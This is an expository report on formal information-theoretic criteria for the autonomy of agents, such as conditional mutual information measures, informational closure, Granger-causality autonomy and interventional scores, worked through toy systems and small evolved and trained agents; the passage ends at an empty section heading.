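# Formal criteria for the autonomy of agents

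## What must a formal definition of autonomy settle?

Autonomy is self-government. The word became prominent in ancient Greece, where, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it described self-governing city-states and almost never individual people. Philosophers now apply it to persons, biologists to organisms, and engineers to robots and vehicles. A formal criterion of autonomy tries to make the idea exact with a rule that takes a description of a system and returns either a verdict (autonomous or not) or a number (how autonomous). Such rules are fairly recent. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed one based on information theory, which they called tentative, and remarked that quantitative measures were surprisingly rare for a concept that so many disciplines treat as basic.

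One reason for the rarity is that the everyday idea of autonomy combines several things, and anyone writing a formula has to choose which of them it describes.

### Three parts of the ordinary idea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into a negative condition, independence from other people's manipulation of how one deliberates and chooses, and a positive one, the capacity to rule oneself. The entry puts the capacity at the core, on the ground that nobody can say which kinds of independence matter until they know what self-rule requires. Schroeder (2020), in *Autonomy and the Perspectives of Its Artificial Implementation*, complains that most definitions name only what must be absent: outside causes, physical determination, coercion or control.

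It is disputed whether autonomy also requires having alternatives. Governing oneself seems to involve choosing, and choosing seems to need more than one option. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of free will treats the freedom to do otherwise separately from being the source of what one does, and its entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that governing oneself does not guarantee a wider range of options. By contrast, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018), by the biologist Keith Farnsworth, lists five conditions for agency and free will, three of which concern alternatives: there is a definite entity to attribute the agency to; it has viable alternative actions; nothing constrains it in exercising at least two of them; a non-random process inside it generates its "will"; and in similar circumstances it might act otherwise, from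 a different internally generated will.

A formal definition has to settle which of the three parts it measures: not being determined from outside, determining oneself, or having alternatives. It also has to settle who or what counts as the outside. Some criteria compare the agent with everything around it, others with one particular party. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which is about groups of humans and artificial agents working together, scores an agent on four counts, all relative to its human supervisors: how far it forms beliefs independently of them, how far it acts outside what they have approved, how far its objective diverges from theirs, and how much it communicates with other agents unsupervised. The last score is $s/(s+d+1)$, where $s$ is the number of communications the agent starts itself and $d$ is the number that humans direct. An agent that starts six communications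 and is directed to make three scores 0.6. It would still score 0.6 if a third party who was not one of its supervisors dictated all six.

### Agents, environments and bits

From here on, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and produces actions that can affect it. Capdepuy (2010) points out that living beings, robots and software can all be seen this way. The environment is everything outside the boundary drawn around the agent, though where to draw that boundary is a separate problem. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps the agent's history of observations to its next action. For example, "turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise" is a complete policy. External control is another agent's power to determine what this agent does, whether or not the other agent uses it.

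Many of the criteria measure influence in bits, and they need three quantities to do it. The *entropy* of a variable $X$ is the uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable tells an observer about another:

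$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. Take a switch that is on half the time and a lamp that obeys it. Switch and lamp have 1 bit of entropy each, but the pair has only 1 bit as well, since the lamp's state follows from the switch's. The mutual information is $1+1-1=1$ bit. If a loose contact makes the lamp do the wrong thing one time in ten, it falls to 0.53 bits. For two unrelated fair coins it is $1+1-2=0$.

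*Conditional mutual information* is what one variable tells an observer about another when the observer already knows a third:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. Suppose one switch controls two lamps. An observer who sees one lamp learns whether the other is lit, which is 1 bit, but learns 0 bits if they can already see the switch. Conditioning can also increase the information. A stairwell lamp often has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and is lit when the two disagree. If people flip both at random, the upstairs switch alone carries 0 bits about the lamp, but it carries the full 1 bit once the position of the downstairs switch is known.

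Let $X$ be the agent's next state, $Y$ its present state and $Z$ the history of its environment. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ then measures what the agent contributes to its own future beyond what can be predicted from that history. Bertschinger and colleagues start from this quantity in formalizing autonomy.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Unscrewing one of the two lamps is an intervention on that lamp. The other stays lit, which shows that the 1 bit of information they share does not come from one lamp acting on the other.

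### Agency, intelligence and randomness

An agent can act without governing herself. *Personal Autonomy* compares such a person to a political leader who holds office while others make the decisions. Only she can initiate her actions, but the motives behind them may owe nothing to her own power to decide. Addiction and brainwashing are the standard examples. Philosophers disagree about what separates such influences from ordinary ones, and their theories appeal to the origin and standing of an agent's motives. Researchers who build agents often use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) discusses a definition of autonomy as acting without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and controlling one's own actions and internal state. Under that definition, a thermostat is an agent but a payroll program is not. The paper finds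 the definition not entirely satisfactory.

Intelligence is harder to separate from autonomy, because some deny that a system can have the first without the second. Schroeder argues that a system without autonomy cannot be intelligent, since it can only react to the outside events that determine its state. The force of this argument depends on what counts as only reacting. Schroeder also grants that information systems are practically always open to outside influence, and locates autonomy instead in a complex structure that keeps its identity through these interactions. A system could then be very good at solving problems that someone else has set, and its skill would not settle whether it governs itself. The engineering definition in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* shows how easily skill can be substituted for autonomy. Under this definition, a system is autonomous with respect to a set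 of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve the goals without external intervention. Its level of autonomy is the measure of the goals multiplied by the measure of the uncertainties. This is useful to know about a machine, but it does not take into account where the goals came from.

Any criterion that rewards freedom from outside causes risks counting random behaviour as autonomous. In an idealised coin toss, nothing in the surroundings predicts the outcome, which is undetermined, with two alternatives and 1 bit of entropy. But the mutual information between one toss and the next is zero, and nothing about the coin determines how it lands, so the coin does not govern itself. Farnsworth argues more generally that an action caused by a random event cannot properly be attributed to the agent in which the event happened. Chance can still play a part in autonomy. Zwick argues in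 *Freedom as a Natural Phenomenon* that freedom can emerge only in systems that are partly determined and partly random. A hare fleeing a dog uses randomness when it zigzags unpredictably, but something in the hare determines when the zigzagging starts.

### Five test systems

The easiest way to judge a proposed criterion is to apply it to particular cases. This report returns to five: a stone, a clock, a thermostat, a remotely operated robot and a foraging animal. Each causes trouble for some natural way of defining self-government precisely.

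Nothing outside a stone lying undisturbed in a field changes its state, so a criterion that requires only the absence of outside influence counts the stone as fully autonomous. But the stone's state never varies, so its entropy is 0 and there is no uncertainty about its future for internal or external factors to explain. A definition of autonomy has to address the difference between resisting outside influence and being inactive.

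The clock is active, and it acts by itself. A simple model of it has two states, tick and tock. To an observer who does not know which comes next, the next state has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty, so knowing everything about the room adds nothing. The clock therefore fully determines its own next state, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, find the same problem with a tape player, which plays on regardless of any musician who joins in, and whose own past is the best predictor of its output. They consider two solutions. The first is to add that a completely predictable system is not autonomous, but they doubt that this is enough, because a tape could be so long and varied that nobody would find it predictable. The second is to look at different variables, such as which tape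 is loaded, whether it is playing and how loud it is. The tape player controls none of these, just as the clock neither winds itself nor sets its own time. The second solution seems better, though it makes the verdict depend on what someone chooses to measure.

A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. In the simplest version, the heater is on exactly when the room is cold, so if the room is cold half the time, temperature and heater share 1 bit of information. A push-button and the machine it works also share 1 bit. Bown and Martin compare an automatic hand drier with one that has a button. The automatic drier's sensor does the same job as the button, though people are tempted to say that this drier observes its surroundings and takes appropriate action. The two driers are alike in predictability and causal influence. A definition that counts the thermostat as more autonomous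 than a doorbell therefore needs a further criterion, such as having a goal.

The robot is hard to classify because it uses its skill to carry out someone else's orders. A distant operator sends the order "close that valve", and the robot works out the footing, grip and force. Whether it governs itself depends on the timescale. Bown and Martin show this with a driverless car. Second by second, the car goes from 0 to 30 kilometres an hour while its "driver" talks on the phone, and the driver's activity predicts none of it. Over an afternoon, the driver's commands (café, school, shops, home) predict the car's location very well. The robot likewise looks independent if the variables are joint angles and controlled if they are tasks. The operator may also send no orders for a week but keep the power to send them, and a record of that week would not show that power.

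Almost everyone wants a definition of autonomy to rank the animal highest, but an animal depends heavily on its surroundings. It goes where the food is, hides when a shadow passes, and starves if the rain fails. A criterion that only penalises such dependence will rank it below the stone. Biologically minded accounts therefore start from openness to the environment. In *What is Autonomy?*, Collier (2002) holds that an autonomous system uses information of its own to change both itself and its surroundings in ways that help it survive. Its degree of autonomy depends on how its own organisation compares with that of its interactions with the environment. *Personal Autonomy* likewise holds that everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not control, and that some of these influences leave self-government intact. A definition must therefore distinguish influences that the agent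 uses from influences that take control of it.

### Watching and intervening

Once the variables and the timescale are fixed, a definition must still settle whether the criterion is computed from a record of what the system did or from what the system would do if someone interfered.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, defines autonomy using Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether adding the past of one series improves the prediction of another. Seth's "G-autonomy" measures how much a variable's own past helps to predict its future, compared with predictions from the past of external variables. This requires only a recording of the system's activity, so nobody needs to open the system up or disturb it. But Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, notes that values computed from observed activity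 depend on the environment in which the agent was evaluated, and so are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

A worse problem is that a record of states can fail to show whether an agent governs its environment or follows it. Suppose an agent and its environment each have one state, 0 or 1, and both start with the same value, chosen by a fair coin. In one world, the agent keeps its own state and the environment copies it, so the agent governs. In the other, the environment keeps its own state and the agent copies it, so the agent follows. In both worlds, both states stay at the starting value forever. The mutual information between the agent's present and next states is 1 bit in both worlds, and conditional on the environment's present state, it is 0 bits in both. Because the records are identical, no calculation on them can tell the two worlds apart, however long the records are. Flipping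 the environment's state by hand distinguishes the worlds in one step, because the agent's state stays the same in the first and flips in the second.

Bertschinger and colleagues identified this ambiguity in their own measure. They recommend conditioning on the environment's history when the system cannot influence its environment, which correctly gives 0 bits for the copying agent. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring that history, which correctly gives 1 bit for the agent that leads. Choosing between these rules requires already knowing whether the system influences the environment or the environment influences the system. For mixed cases, they define a causal version of the measure, which also requires knowing how the parts interact.

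Interventions also help because a system may never visit most of its possible states on its own. Albantakis points out that an experimenter who sets it into each state can learn how it would react there. This is especially useful for finding out whether a system has alternatives. If an animal always drinks at the same pool, the entropy of its recorded choices is zero, whether or not it would go elsewhere if the pool dried up. However, the experimenter must decide how often to impose each state, for instance all equally often or as often as they occur naturally. Albantakis describes measures of both kinds.

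Bown and Martin think that measures of autonomy improve with knowledge of a system's internal workings, and that an accurate picture requires actively testing the system as well as listening to it. Even full knowledge of the mechanism leaves one kind of case open, which Bertschinger and colleagues call synergetic. In such a case, an agent's next state depends on its own state and the environment's in the way the stairwell lamp depends on its two switches. Flipping either one always changes the outcome, but neither alone determines it, so there is still no answer to how much of the outcome was the agent's own, even though every intervention gives a clear result.

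## How much of an agent's next state comes from the agent itself?

An observer can use information about an agent, its environment, or both to predict the agent's next state. *Autonomy*, the 2008 proposal by Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost, measures self-government by counting the bits of this information that come from the agent. Counting them is difficult because the agent and the environment often supply the same bit. Sometimes neither supplies any information unless the observer also knows the other, as with the stairwell lamp and its two switches.

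### Two ways to divide the credit

Time runs in steps. At step $n$ the agent is in state $S_n$ and the environment is in state $E_n$, and these two, perhaps with some chance added, determine $S_{n+1}$. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, put sensors and motors in between: the agent receives only an observation that depends on $E_n$, and it affects the environment only through an action that depends on $S_n$. Let $T = I(S_{n+1};S_n,E_n)$ be the number of bits that the two present states together carry about the agent's next state. The chain rule, a standard identity of information theory, splits this total in two ways:

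$$T = I(S_{n+1};E_n) + I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n)$$

$$T = I(S_{n+1};S_n) + I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

The first split credits the environment with everything it can predict and leaves the agent the remainder. The second credits the agent first. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use both splits to look for biological individuals, and call the first "environmental determination" and the second "genomic determination". The agent's share under each split gives a measure of autonomy:

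$$A_m = I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n,E_{n-1},\dots,E_{n-m})$$

$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n)$$

$A_m$ is for agents driven by their environment and $A^*$ for agents that drive it. Swapping them gives wrong answers. If a monitor in a robot's environment displays the robot's posture, anyone who can see the monitor learns nothing more by looking at the robot. $A_0$ is then 0, as though the monitor moved the robot. $A^*$ avoids this mistake because its value doesn't depend on the monitor. Using $A^*$ on an agent driven by its environment causes the opposite mistake, because the agent gets credit for the steadiness of whatever it copies.

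The index $m$ sets how much of the environment's past the observer takes into account, and it can change the measured autonomy. Take an agent that only remembers the last two tosses of a coin in its environment. Its next state will consist of the current toss and the one before. An observer who knows only the current toss can still learn the previous one from the agent, so $A_0=1$ bit. An observer who knows both tosses learns nothing from the agent, so $A_1=0$. Albantakis leaves open whether memories of the environment should add to an agent's autonomy. Bertschinger's 2009 research summary, also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

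If an agent cannot influence its environment, its present state depends only on the environment's past, the agent's own starting state, and any chance events inside the agent. Conditioning on the environment's entire past therefore leaves only the last two to count toward the agent's autonomy. This excludes everything the agent has learned from experience, which seems too strict for an animal that has spent years learning where to find food.

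### Informational closure

The term $I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$ in the second split is the flow of new information from the environment into the agent. When this flow is zero, the agent is *informationally closed*. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces this definition to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues, who wanted to formalize the idea that one can describe a closed system without referring to its environment. Barnett and Seth (2021) develop a related idea, "dynamical independence", for large-scale variables that follow their own laws, distinct from those of the small-scale parts.

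Closure does not mean that the environment has no effect. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, it means only that the agent's own state already predicts whatever influence arrives. A sealed box is closed in a trivial way, since the environment tells the observer nothing about it. To pick out the more interesting case, Bertschinger and colleagues define *non-trivial informational closure* (NTIC) as the information the environment carries about the agent's next state, minus the flow:

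$$\text{NTIC} = I(S_{n+1};E_n) - I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

The relation to the autonomy measures follows from the two splits. Both add up to the same total, so

$$A^* + I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n) = I(S_{n+1};E_n) + A_0$$

and moving the terms across gives

$$A^* - A_0 = I(S_{n+1};E_n) - I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n) = \text{NTIC}$$

The same steps work for a longer history, with $A_m$ in place of $A_0$. The two measures therefore differ by exactly the closure.

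A positive NTIC is supposed to mean that the agent models its environment. Suppose an animal is active at night and rests by day, with one time step for each. Its present state predicts its next state perfectly, so $A^*=1$ bit. Whether it is now light or dark predicts the next state just as well, so $A_0=0$ and NTIC is 1 bit. An animal with an internal clock in step with the sun would give these values, but so would an animal with no clock that wakes when the light goes and lies down when it returns. Putting the animal in a dark cave would distinguish the two cases. Albantakis adds that a large NTIC does not guarantee a small flow, because NTIC is a difference and its first term may be very large.

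### Four update rules

The smallest useful test has one bit for the agent and one for the environment. The environment sets its bit by tossing a fair coin at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent's present bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the environment's. The agent sets its next bit by one of four rules: it keeps its present bit, copies the environment's, takes the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of the two (1 if they differ and 0 if they agree), or tosses a fair coin of its own.

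| Rule for the next state | $A_0$ | $A^*$ | Flow from environment | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Toss a fresh coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the agent's bit settles the next state and the environment is irrelevant. Under the second, the roles are reversed. The fresh coin is informationally closed, since nothing flows in, yet it scores 0 on both autonomy measures, so neither mistakes randomness for self-government. Writing $A_0$ as a difference of two uncertainties makes the reason visible:

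$$A_0 = H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n,E_n)$$

The first term measures the variety in the agent's behaviour that the environment does not explain, and the second measures how much of that variety is noise. Both terms are 1 bit for the coin.

The two measures give different values for exclusive-or, the stairwell lamp's rule. The agent's bit alone carries no information about the outcome, so $A^*$ is 0, but given the environment's bit, it determines the outcome, so $A_0$ is 1.

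### Bits that belong to neither side

*Partial information decomposition* is a way of sorting the total into four parts: information that only the agent's state supplies (unique to the agent), information that only the environment's state supplies (unique to the environment), information available from either (shared), and information available only from both together (synergistic). The ordinary quantities are sums of these parts:

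$$I(S_{n+1};S_n) = \text{shared} + \text{unique}_S$$

$$I(S_{n+1};E_n) = \text{shared} + \text{unique}_E$$

$$I(S_{n+1};S_n,E_n) = \text{shared} + \text{unique}_S + \text{unique}_E + \text{synergistic}$$

Subtracting the second line from the third gives $A_0 = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique}_S$. The first line is $A^* = \text{shared} + \text{unique}_S$. NTIC is the difference $A^* - A_0$, so it equals shared minus synergistic information, which explains the −1 in the table. At one point Krakauer and colleagues expect NTIC to be high when individual and environment combine in complex synergistic ways, but by their own definition synergy lowers it.

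In the four-rule example, only one division of the information is possible, provided that no part can be negative. Keeping the bit gives 1 bit unique to the agent, copying gives 1 bit unique to the environment, and the exclusive-or gives 1 synergistic bit. Usually, though, the division is not fully determined, because there are three equations for four unknowns. For example, suppose an animal keeps grazing only if it was already grazing and no predator is in sight, where each condition holds half the time, independently. Then $A_0$ is 0.5 bits and $A^*$ is 0.31 bits, but the part unique to the animal could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits. Determining that part requires a further definition, and researchers have proposed many without agreeing on one. Ingel and colleagues calculated their results with two of these definitions and got qualitatively similar answers.

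Whether synergy should count as autonomy is disputed. The case for counting it is that nobody can predict an exclusive-or agent without knowing the agent's own state, and setting the environment's bit without that knowledge doesn't determine the outcome. But the agent's state alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Ingel and colleagues suspect that autonomy has more to do with information that only the agent has, and suggest that unique information may be a better measure than $A_0$, though they leave the question open. They also suggest that shared information may be better than $A^*$ for an agent that drives its environment. A 2006 working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had already described the underlying issue as how to attribute control, meaning responsibility for the observed effects.

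A small change to the exclusive-or example strengthens the case against counting synergy. Suppose a controller can read the agent's bit before setting the environment's. It can then force any next state. To produce a 1, it sends 1 if the agent's bit is 0, and 0 if the agent's bit is 1. If the controller picks each next state by tossing a fair coin, the environment's bits still look like independent coin tosses, and the whole record has the same statistics as before. $A_0$ is therefore still 1 bit, the maximum, even though the controller dictates every state of the agent. Unique information is 0 in both cases, which is right at least for the controlled agent.

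### Seth's linear version

Estimating all these probabilities takes a lot of data, especially when states are continuous. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, introduced G-autonomy, which needs only linear regression and which the 2010 paper *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* developed further. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the formula for an agent with several variables. Let $X_t$ be the agent's state at time $t$ and $Z_t$ the state of its surroundings. The first regression predicts $X_t$ from the past of $Z$ alone and leaves errors $\varepsilon_t$. The second adds the past of $X$ and leaves errors $\varepsilon'_t$. G-autonomy is then

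$$\mathcal{A}_{X\mid Z} = \ln\frac{|\Sigma(\varepsilon_t)|}{|\Sigma(\varepsilon'_t)|}$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. For a single variable, this is just the variance of the errors. If the agent's past does not help, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

For an example, let the agent follow the rule

$$X_t = aX_{t-1} + bZ_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is internal noise and the environment's values are independent of one another and of the noise. With the environment's whole past in both regressions, the score is $-\ln(1-a^2)$. For $a=0.8$ it is 1.02. The number $b$, which says how hard the environment pushes the agent, drops out entirely. An agent that its surroundings barely touch and one that they throw about violently get the same score if they retain the same fraction of their previous state. With only the environment's latest value in the regressions,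 $b$ matters again, in the wrong direction: for $a=0.8$, $b=1$ and noise and environment each of variance 1, the score rises to 1.52. The increase comes from the agent's memory of earlier pushes, much as the agent that remembered two coin tosses scored on $A_0$ but not on $A_1$.

The resemblance is exact for Gaussian (normally distributed) variables. Barrett and colleagues report that Granger causality between such variables is twice the corresponding information flow, and by the same reasoning G-autonomy is twice the corresponding $A_m$, if both use natural logarithms. Linear regression captures all the dependence between Gaussian variables, but it can miss nonlinear dependence between other variables entirely. For example, if the exclusive-or agent's two states are written as −1 and +1, neither its own bit nor the environment's has any linear relation to the outcome, so G-autonomy is 0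 even though $A_0$ is at its maximum.

The monitor problem also affects G-autonomy. Barrett and colleagues describe an autonomous element that stops being autonomous when a duplicate of it is added to the external variables. The element's own past then no longer helps predict its future, although the pair together remains autonomous. *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* (Seth, 2011) explains that the method also requires each time series to have a constant mean and variance. Data from an animal that is growing or learning may well fail this condition, in which case researchers have to transform the data or cut it into short stretches.

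### Setting the agent's state by hand

All the measures so far use a record of what happened, which may not distinguish an agent that leads its environment from one that follows it. The interventional version of $A^*$ corrects this. An experimenter sets the agent's state by hand, choosing each state as often as it normally occurs, and leaves the environment as it is. Because the experimenter chose the state without looking at the environment, any correlation the environment had created between them disappears. Writing $\hat{s}$ for a state set by hand, the probability of each next state $s'$ is

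$$p(s'\mid\hat{s}) = \sum_e p(e)\,p(s'\mid s,e)$$

and the interventional measure is the mutual information between the imposed state and the next one:

$$\hat{A}^* = \sum_{s,s'} p(s)\,p(s'\mid\hat{s})\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid\hat{s})}{\sum_r p(r)\,p(s'\mid\hat{r})}$$

In the two worlds with identical records, $\hat{A}^*$ is 1 bit when the environment copies the agent and 0 when the agent copies the environment.

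The timescale matters even with interventions. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on one step after the room becomes cold, and off one step after it stops being cold. The room is warm one step after the heater was on, and cold one step after it was off. The heater and room then repeat a four-step cycle. From one step to the next, with all four points in the cycle equally likely, the thermostat scores 0 on $A_0$, $A^*$ and $\hat{A}^*$. If we look only at every second step, the heater is always in the opposite state from last time, and all three scores are 1 bit. Flipping the heater by hand does change its state two steps later, because the influence travels through the room and back. The measures do not show whether this loop makes the thermostat self-governing or just slow to react.

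*Effective information*, which Albantakis also reviews, is calculated by setting a system to each of its states equally often, however rare those states are in practice. A switch that stays wherever someone puts it, but is in the "on" position 99% of the time, scores 0.08 bits on $\hat{A}^*$ and 1 bit on effective information. A stone also scores well on effective information, because it stays turned over when someone turns it over. An animal that restores its normal body temperature after any disturbance scores badly. If temperature is the only variable and the animal recovers within one step, its effective information is 0, because its next state is the same whatever the experimenter did. Systems score higher when they preserve differences between their states, but much of what an animal does to look after itself removes those differences.

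### Frozen and predictable agents

The rule "keep your own bit" describes an agent that never does anything, and it scored the maximum on both measures. The same problem occurs with more than two states. A frozen system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states scores 3 bits, the most that eight states allow. Similarly, in linear models, $-\ln(1-a^2)$ grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1 and the agent approaches complete inertia.

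The 3 bits come from the observer's uncertainty about where the system started. An observer who knows the starting state, or who estimates the probabilities from one long recording of one stone, finds an entropy of 0 and a score of 0. Ingel and colleagues had a version of this problem because they used the long-run fraction of time that agent and environment spend in each combination of states, which can depend on how they start. Drawing the starting states at random changed the scores considerably, at least in the first half of an agent's training, and they thought fixed starting states gave a better picture of the agent's behaviour.

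Their choice would give the stone 0, as it should, but it would not help with the clock. A clock spends half its time on "tick" and half on "tock", so over a long recording $A^*$ is 1 bit, even if everybody knows the clock's current state. If the observer instead calculates the probabilities for one particular step, knowing how the clock started, the same mechanism scores 0.

None of the measures based on the record can exceed the entropy of the next state. An agent whose next state is certain in advance therefore scores zero, whatever makes it certain. For example, an animal that always drinks at the same pool scores zero for its choice of pool. $A_0$ is also zero for any agent whose next state follows from the environment. This is a problem for well-adapted agents, because an observer who knows the best response to each situation can predict what they will do. Bown and Martin quote the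 reply of Bertschinger and colleagues, who require an adaptive system to be "capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment". Differing objectives raise $A_0$ if the agent's state records which one it is pursuing. But they raise it even if a manufacturer fixed each agent's objective at random and the observer just doesn't know which objective this agent has, as with the frozen system, where the position is fixed instead of the objective.

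### The remotely operated robot

Suppose the robot always adopts whichever of two tasks the operator ordered last. The operator orders each task half the time and repeats the previous order nine times in ten. The robot's legs alternate left and right by themselves, and the observer does not know which leg moves first.

| Part of the robot's state | $A_0$ | $A^*$ | $\hat{A}^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
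| Leg movement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1.53 | 1 |

$A_0$ is correctly zero for the robot's task, but only because the observer counted the orders as part of the environment. If the observer had recorded the terrain and overlooked the radio link, $A_0$ would have been 1.53 bits as well. $A^*$ attributes the operator's consistency to the robot. If the operator repeats orders 99 times in 100, $A^*$ for the task rises to 0.92 bits and the flow of information from operator to robot falls from 0.47 to 0.08 bits. If the operator were perfectly predictable, the flow would be zero, even though the robot would still be following orders. Bown and Martin note that flow measures have this weakness, since the measured influence of one system on another can be low when the first determines the second but is itself very predictable.

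Setting the robot's task by hand shows that the operator determines the task, because the robot returns to the ordered one at the next step. The full state still scores 1 bit for walking. A single total can therefore give a robot a high score for controlling its own legs, even when the question is who decides where it goes.

Now suppose the robot keeps its own task unless an order arrives, and the operator never sends one. $A_0$, $A^*$ and $\hat{A}^*$ all give the robot a full bit for its task, as if there were no operator. $\hat{A}^*$ leaves the environment in its usual states, which never include an order. Albantakis uses an interventional version of $A_m$ that sets the agent's sensors to every possible state equally often. With three possible signals (silence, "first task" and "second task"), the robot decides for itself only when there is silence, and its score for the task drops to one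 third of a bit. The drop reflects the operator's unused power, but its size depends on how many signals the receiver can distinguish. If the operator had nine buttons that each impose a task, the score would be one tenth of a bit, even though two buttons would give the operator the same control over the robot.

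## What do these measures show when applied to working agents?

Two small studies have calculated these scores for agents performing a task. In 2021, Albantakis evolved tiny networks to follow a path. In 2022, Ingel and colleagues tracked agents as they trained on a food-gathering task and a pattern-copying task. These agents are very simple by current standards, but their small size lets researchers work out what a score of, say, 1 bit consists of.

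### Evolving agents to follow a path

Albantakis studied "Markov brains", networks of on/off units whose wiring and logic both evolve by mutation and selection. Each agent had four or five sensors available, up to four hidden units (which have no direct contact with the outside) and three motor units. Nothing in its operation was random. It earned points for each location it visited along a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns.

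In the fixed condition, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right, so agents could evolve with the meanings built in. In the two-symbol and four-symbol conditions, the simulation assigned the meanings at random on every trial, so the agent had to find out what each symbol meant and remember it. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times per condition and took one agent from the last generation of each run. All 50 agents from the fixed condition completed every path, as did 31 of 50 from the two-symbol condition and 16 of 50 from the four-symbol condition. These 97 agents also passed a test on two new maps.

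Observed autonomy was $A_3$, with the agent's last four sensor readings representing the environment. For agents without randomness, this is the uncertainty about the agent's state that remains once the observer knows those readings. It was close to 0 bits in the fixed condition and about 1 bit in the other two. It hardly varied between agents in the same condition, even when they had evolved very different wiring.

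Albantakis thinks the 1 bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean on the current trial, which the simulation decides. The four-symbol condition would not necessarily raise the score, because none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors needed to tell four symbols apart, and two used neither. An observer who knew the sensor readings from further back might also be able to work out the meaning, and the score could then fall to 0.

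$A^*$, the information that the agent's present state carries about its next one, also differed between the conditions. It depended somewhat more on how the agents were built, since the highest values in each condition came from agents with loops among their hidden units. But its correlation with the entropy of the agent's states was 0.99, so among these agents it mostly measured how varied their activity was.

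### Measures that depend on the wiring

The interventional score, computed with the sensors set to every combination equally often, was also higher in the two memory conditions, but it varied considerably between agents within a condition. Its correlation with the observed score was 0.70. Most of that correlation must come from the gap between the fixed condition and the other two, because the observed score hardly varied within a condition. The observed score therefore does little to predict how the interventional score differs between agents that do the same task.

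Some of the extra variation may not matter for autonomy. One sensor switches on when the agent is on the path, and another when it is off the path. Setting the sensors to every combination includes switching both on at once, which never happens in the task, and it is unclear why the agent's reaction to this contradictory input should count towards its autonomy.

Albantakis also calculated a structural measure, the size of the largest group of units in which every unit can influence every other through some chain of connections. This helps check the common idea that an autonomous system must form a unified whole. In a feed-forward network, where signals between units travel in only one direction, each such group has just one member. Most agents in the fixed condition were feed-forward, but agents with and without feed-forward networks evolved in all three conditions. One feed-forward agent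 completed every path in the two-symbol condition. It could hold a memory because some of its hidden units fed back into themselves.

*Integrated information*, written $\Phi$, comes from a theory of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much more a system's parts constrain one another than they would if the system were cut in two where the cut makes the least difference. Suppose one pair of on/off units each keep their own value, while another pair swap values at every step. Each pair has four states, and its present state always determines the next, so both pairs score 2 bits on effective information. Cutting the first pair apart changes nothing, so its $\Phi$ is 0, but cutting the second pair apart destroys the swap, so its $\Phi$ is positive. Unlike effective information, $\Phi$ therefore distinguishes one system from two unconnected systems treated as one. Among the evolved agents,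 $\Phi$ was 0 by definition for those without loops between units, and it had no clear correlation with either the flow of information from the environment or NTIC.

*Actual causation* concerns single events, such as which earlier states caused the agent to turn left just now. In simplified form, the strength of a candidate cause $x$ of an action $y$ is

$$\alpha(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p_{\text{cut}}(x\mid y)}$$

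where both probabilities come from interventions, and the lower one applies after cutting the link between $x$ and $y$. The strongest candidate is the actual cause. If it includes both sensors and hidden units, a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, divides the credit by averaging what each contributes over every order in which one could add them. The result is the hidden units' share in causing the agent's actions.

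This share varied widely within every condition and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent from the two-symbol condition scored high on the share, on interventional autonomy and on $\Phi$. Another agent, from the fixed condition, had a high share but low interventional autonomy and a $\Phi$ of 0. A relay would produce the same combination. If the motors take input only from hidden units, and the hidden units only copy the sensors, then the hidden units directly cause everything the agent does, even though they add nothing. The remotely operated robot would get the maximum share if one of its internal units passed on the operator's orders. Albantakis notes that the framework can also trace causes further back, which would reveal the relay, but the share in this study counted only direct causes.

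### Does it matter how an agent works inside?

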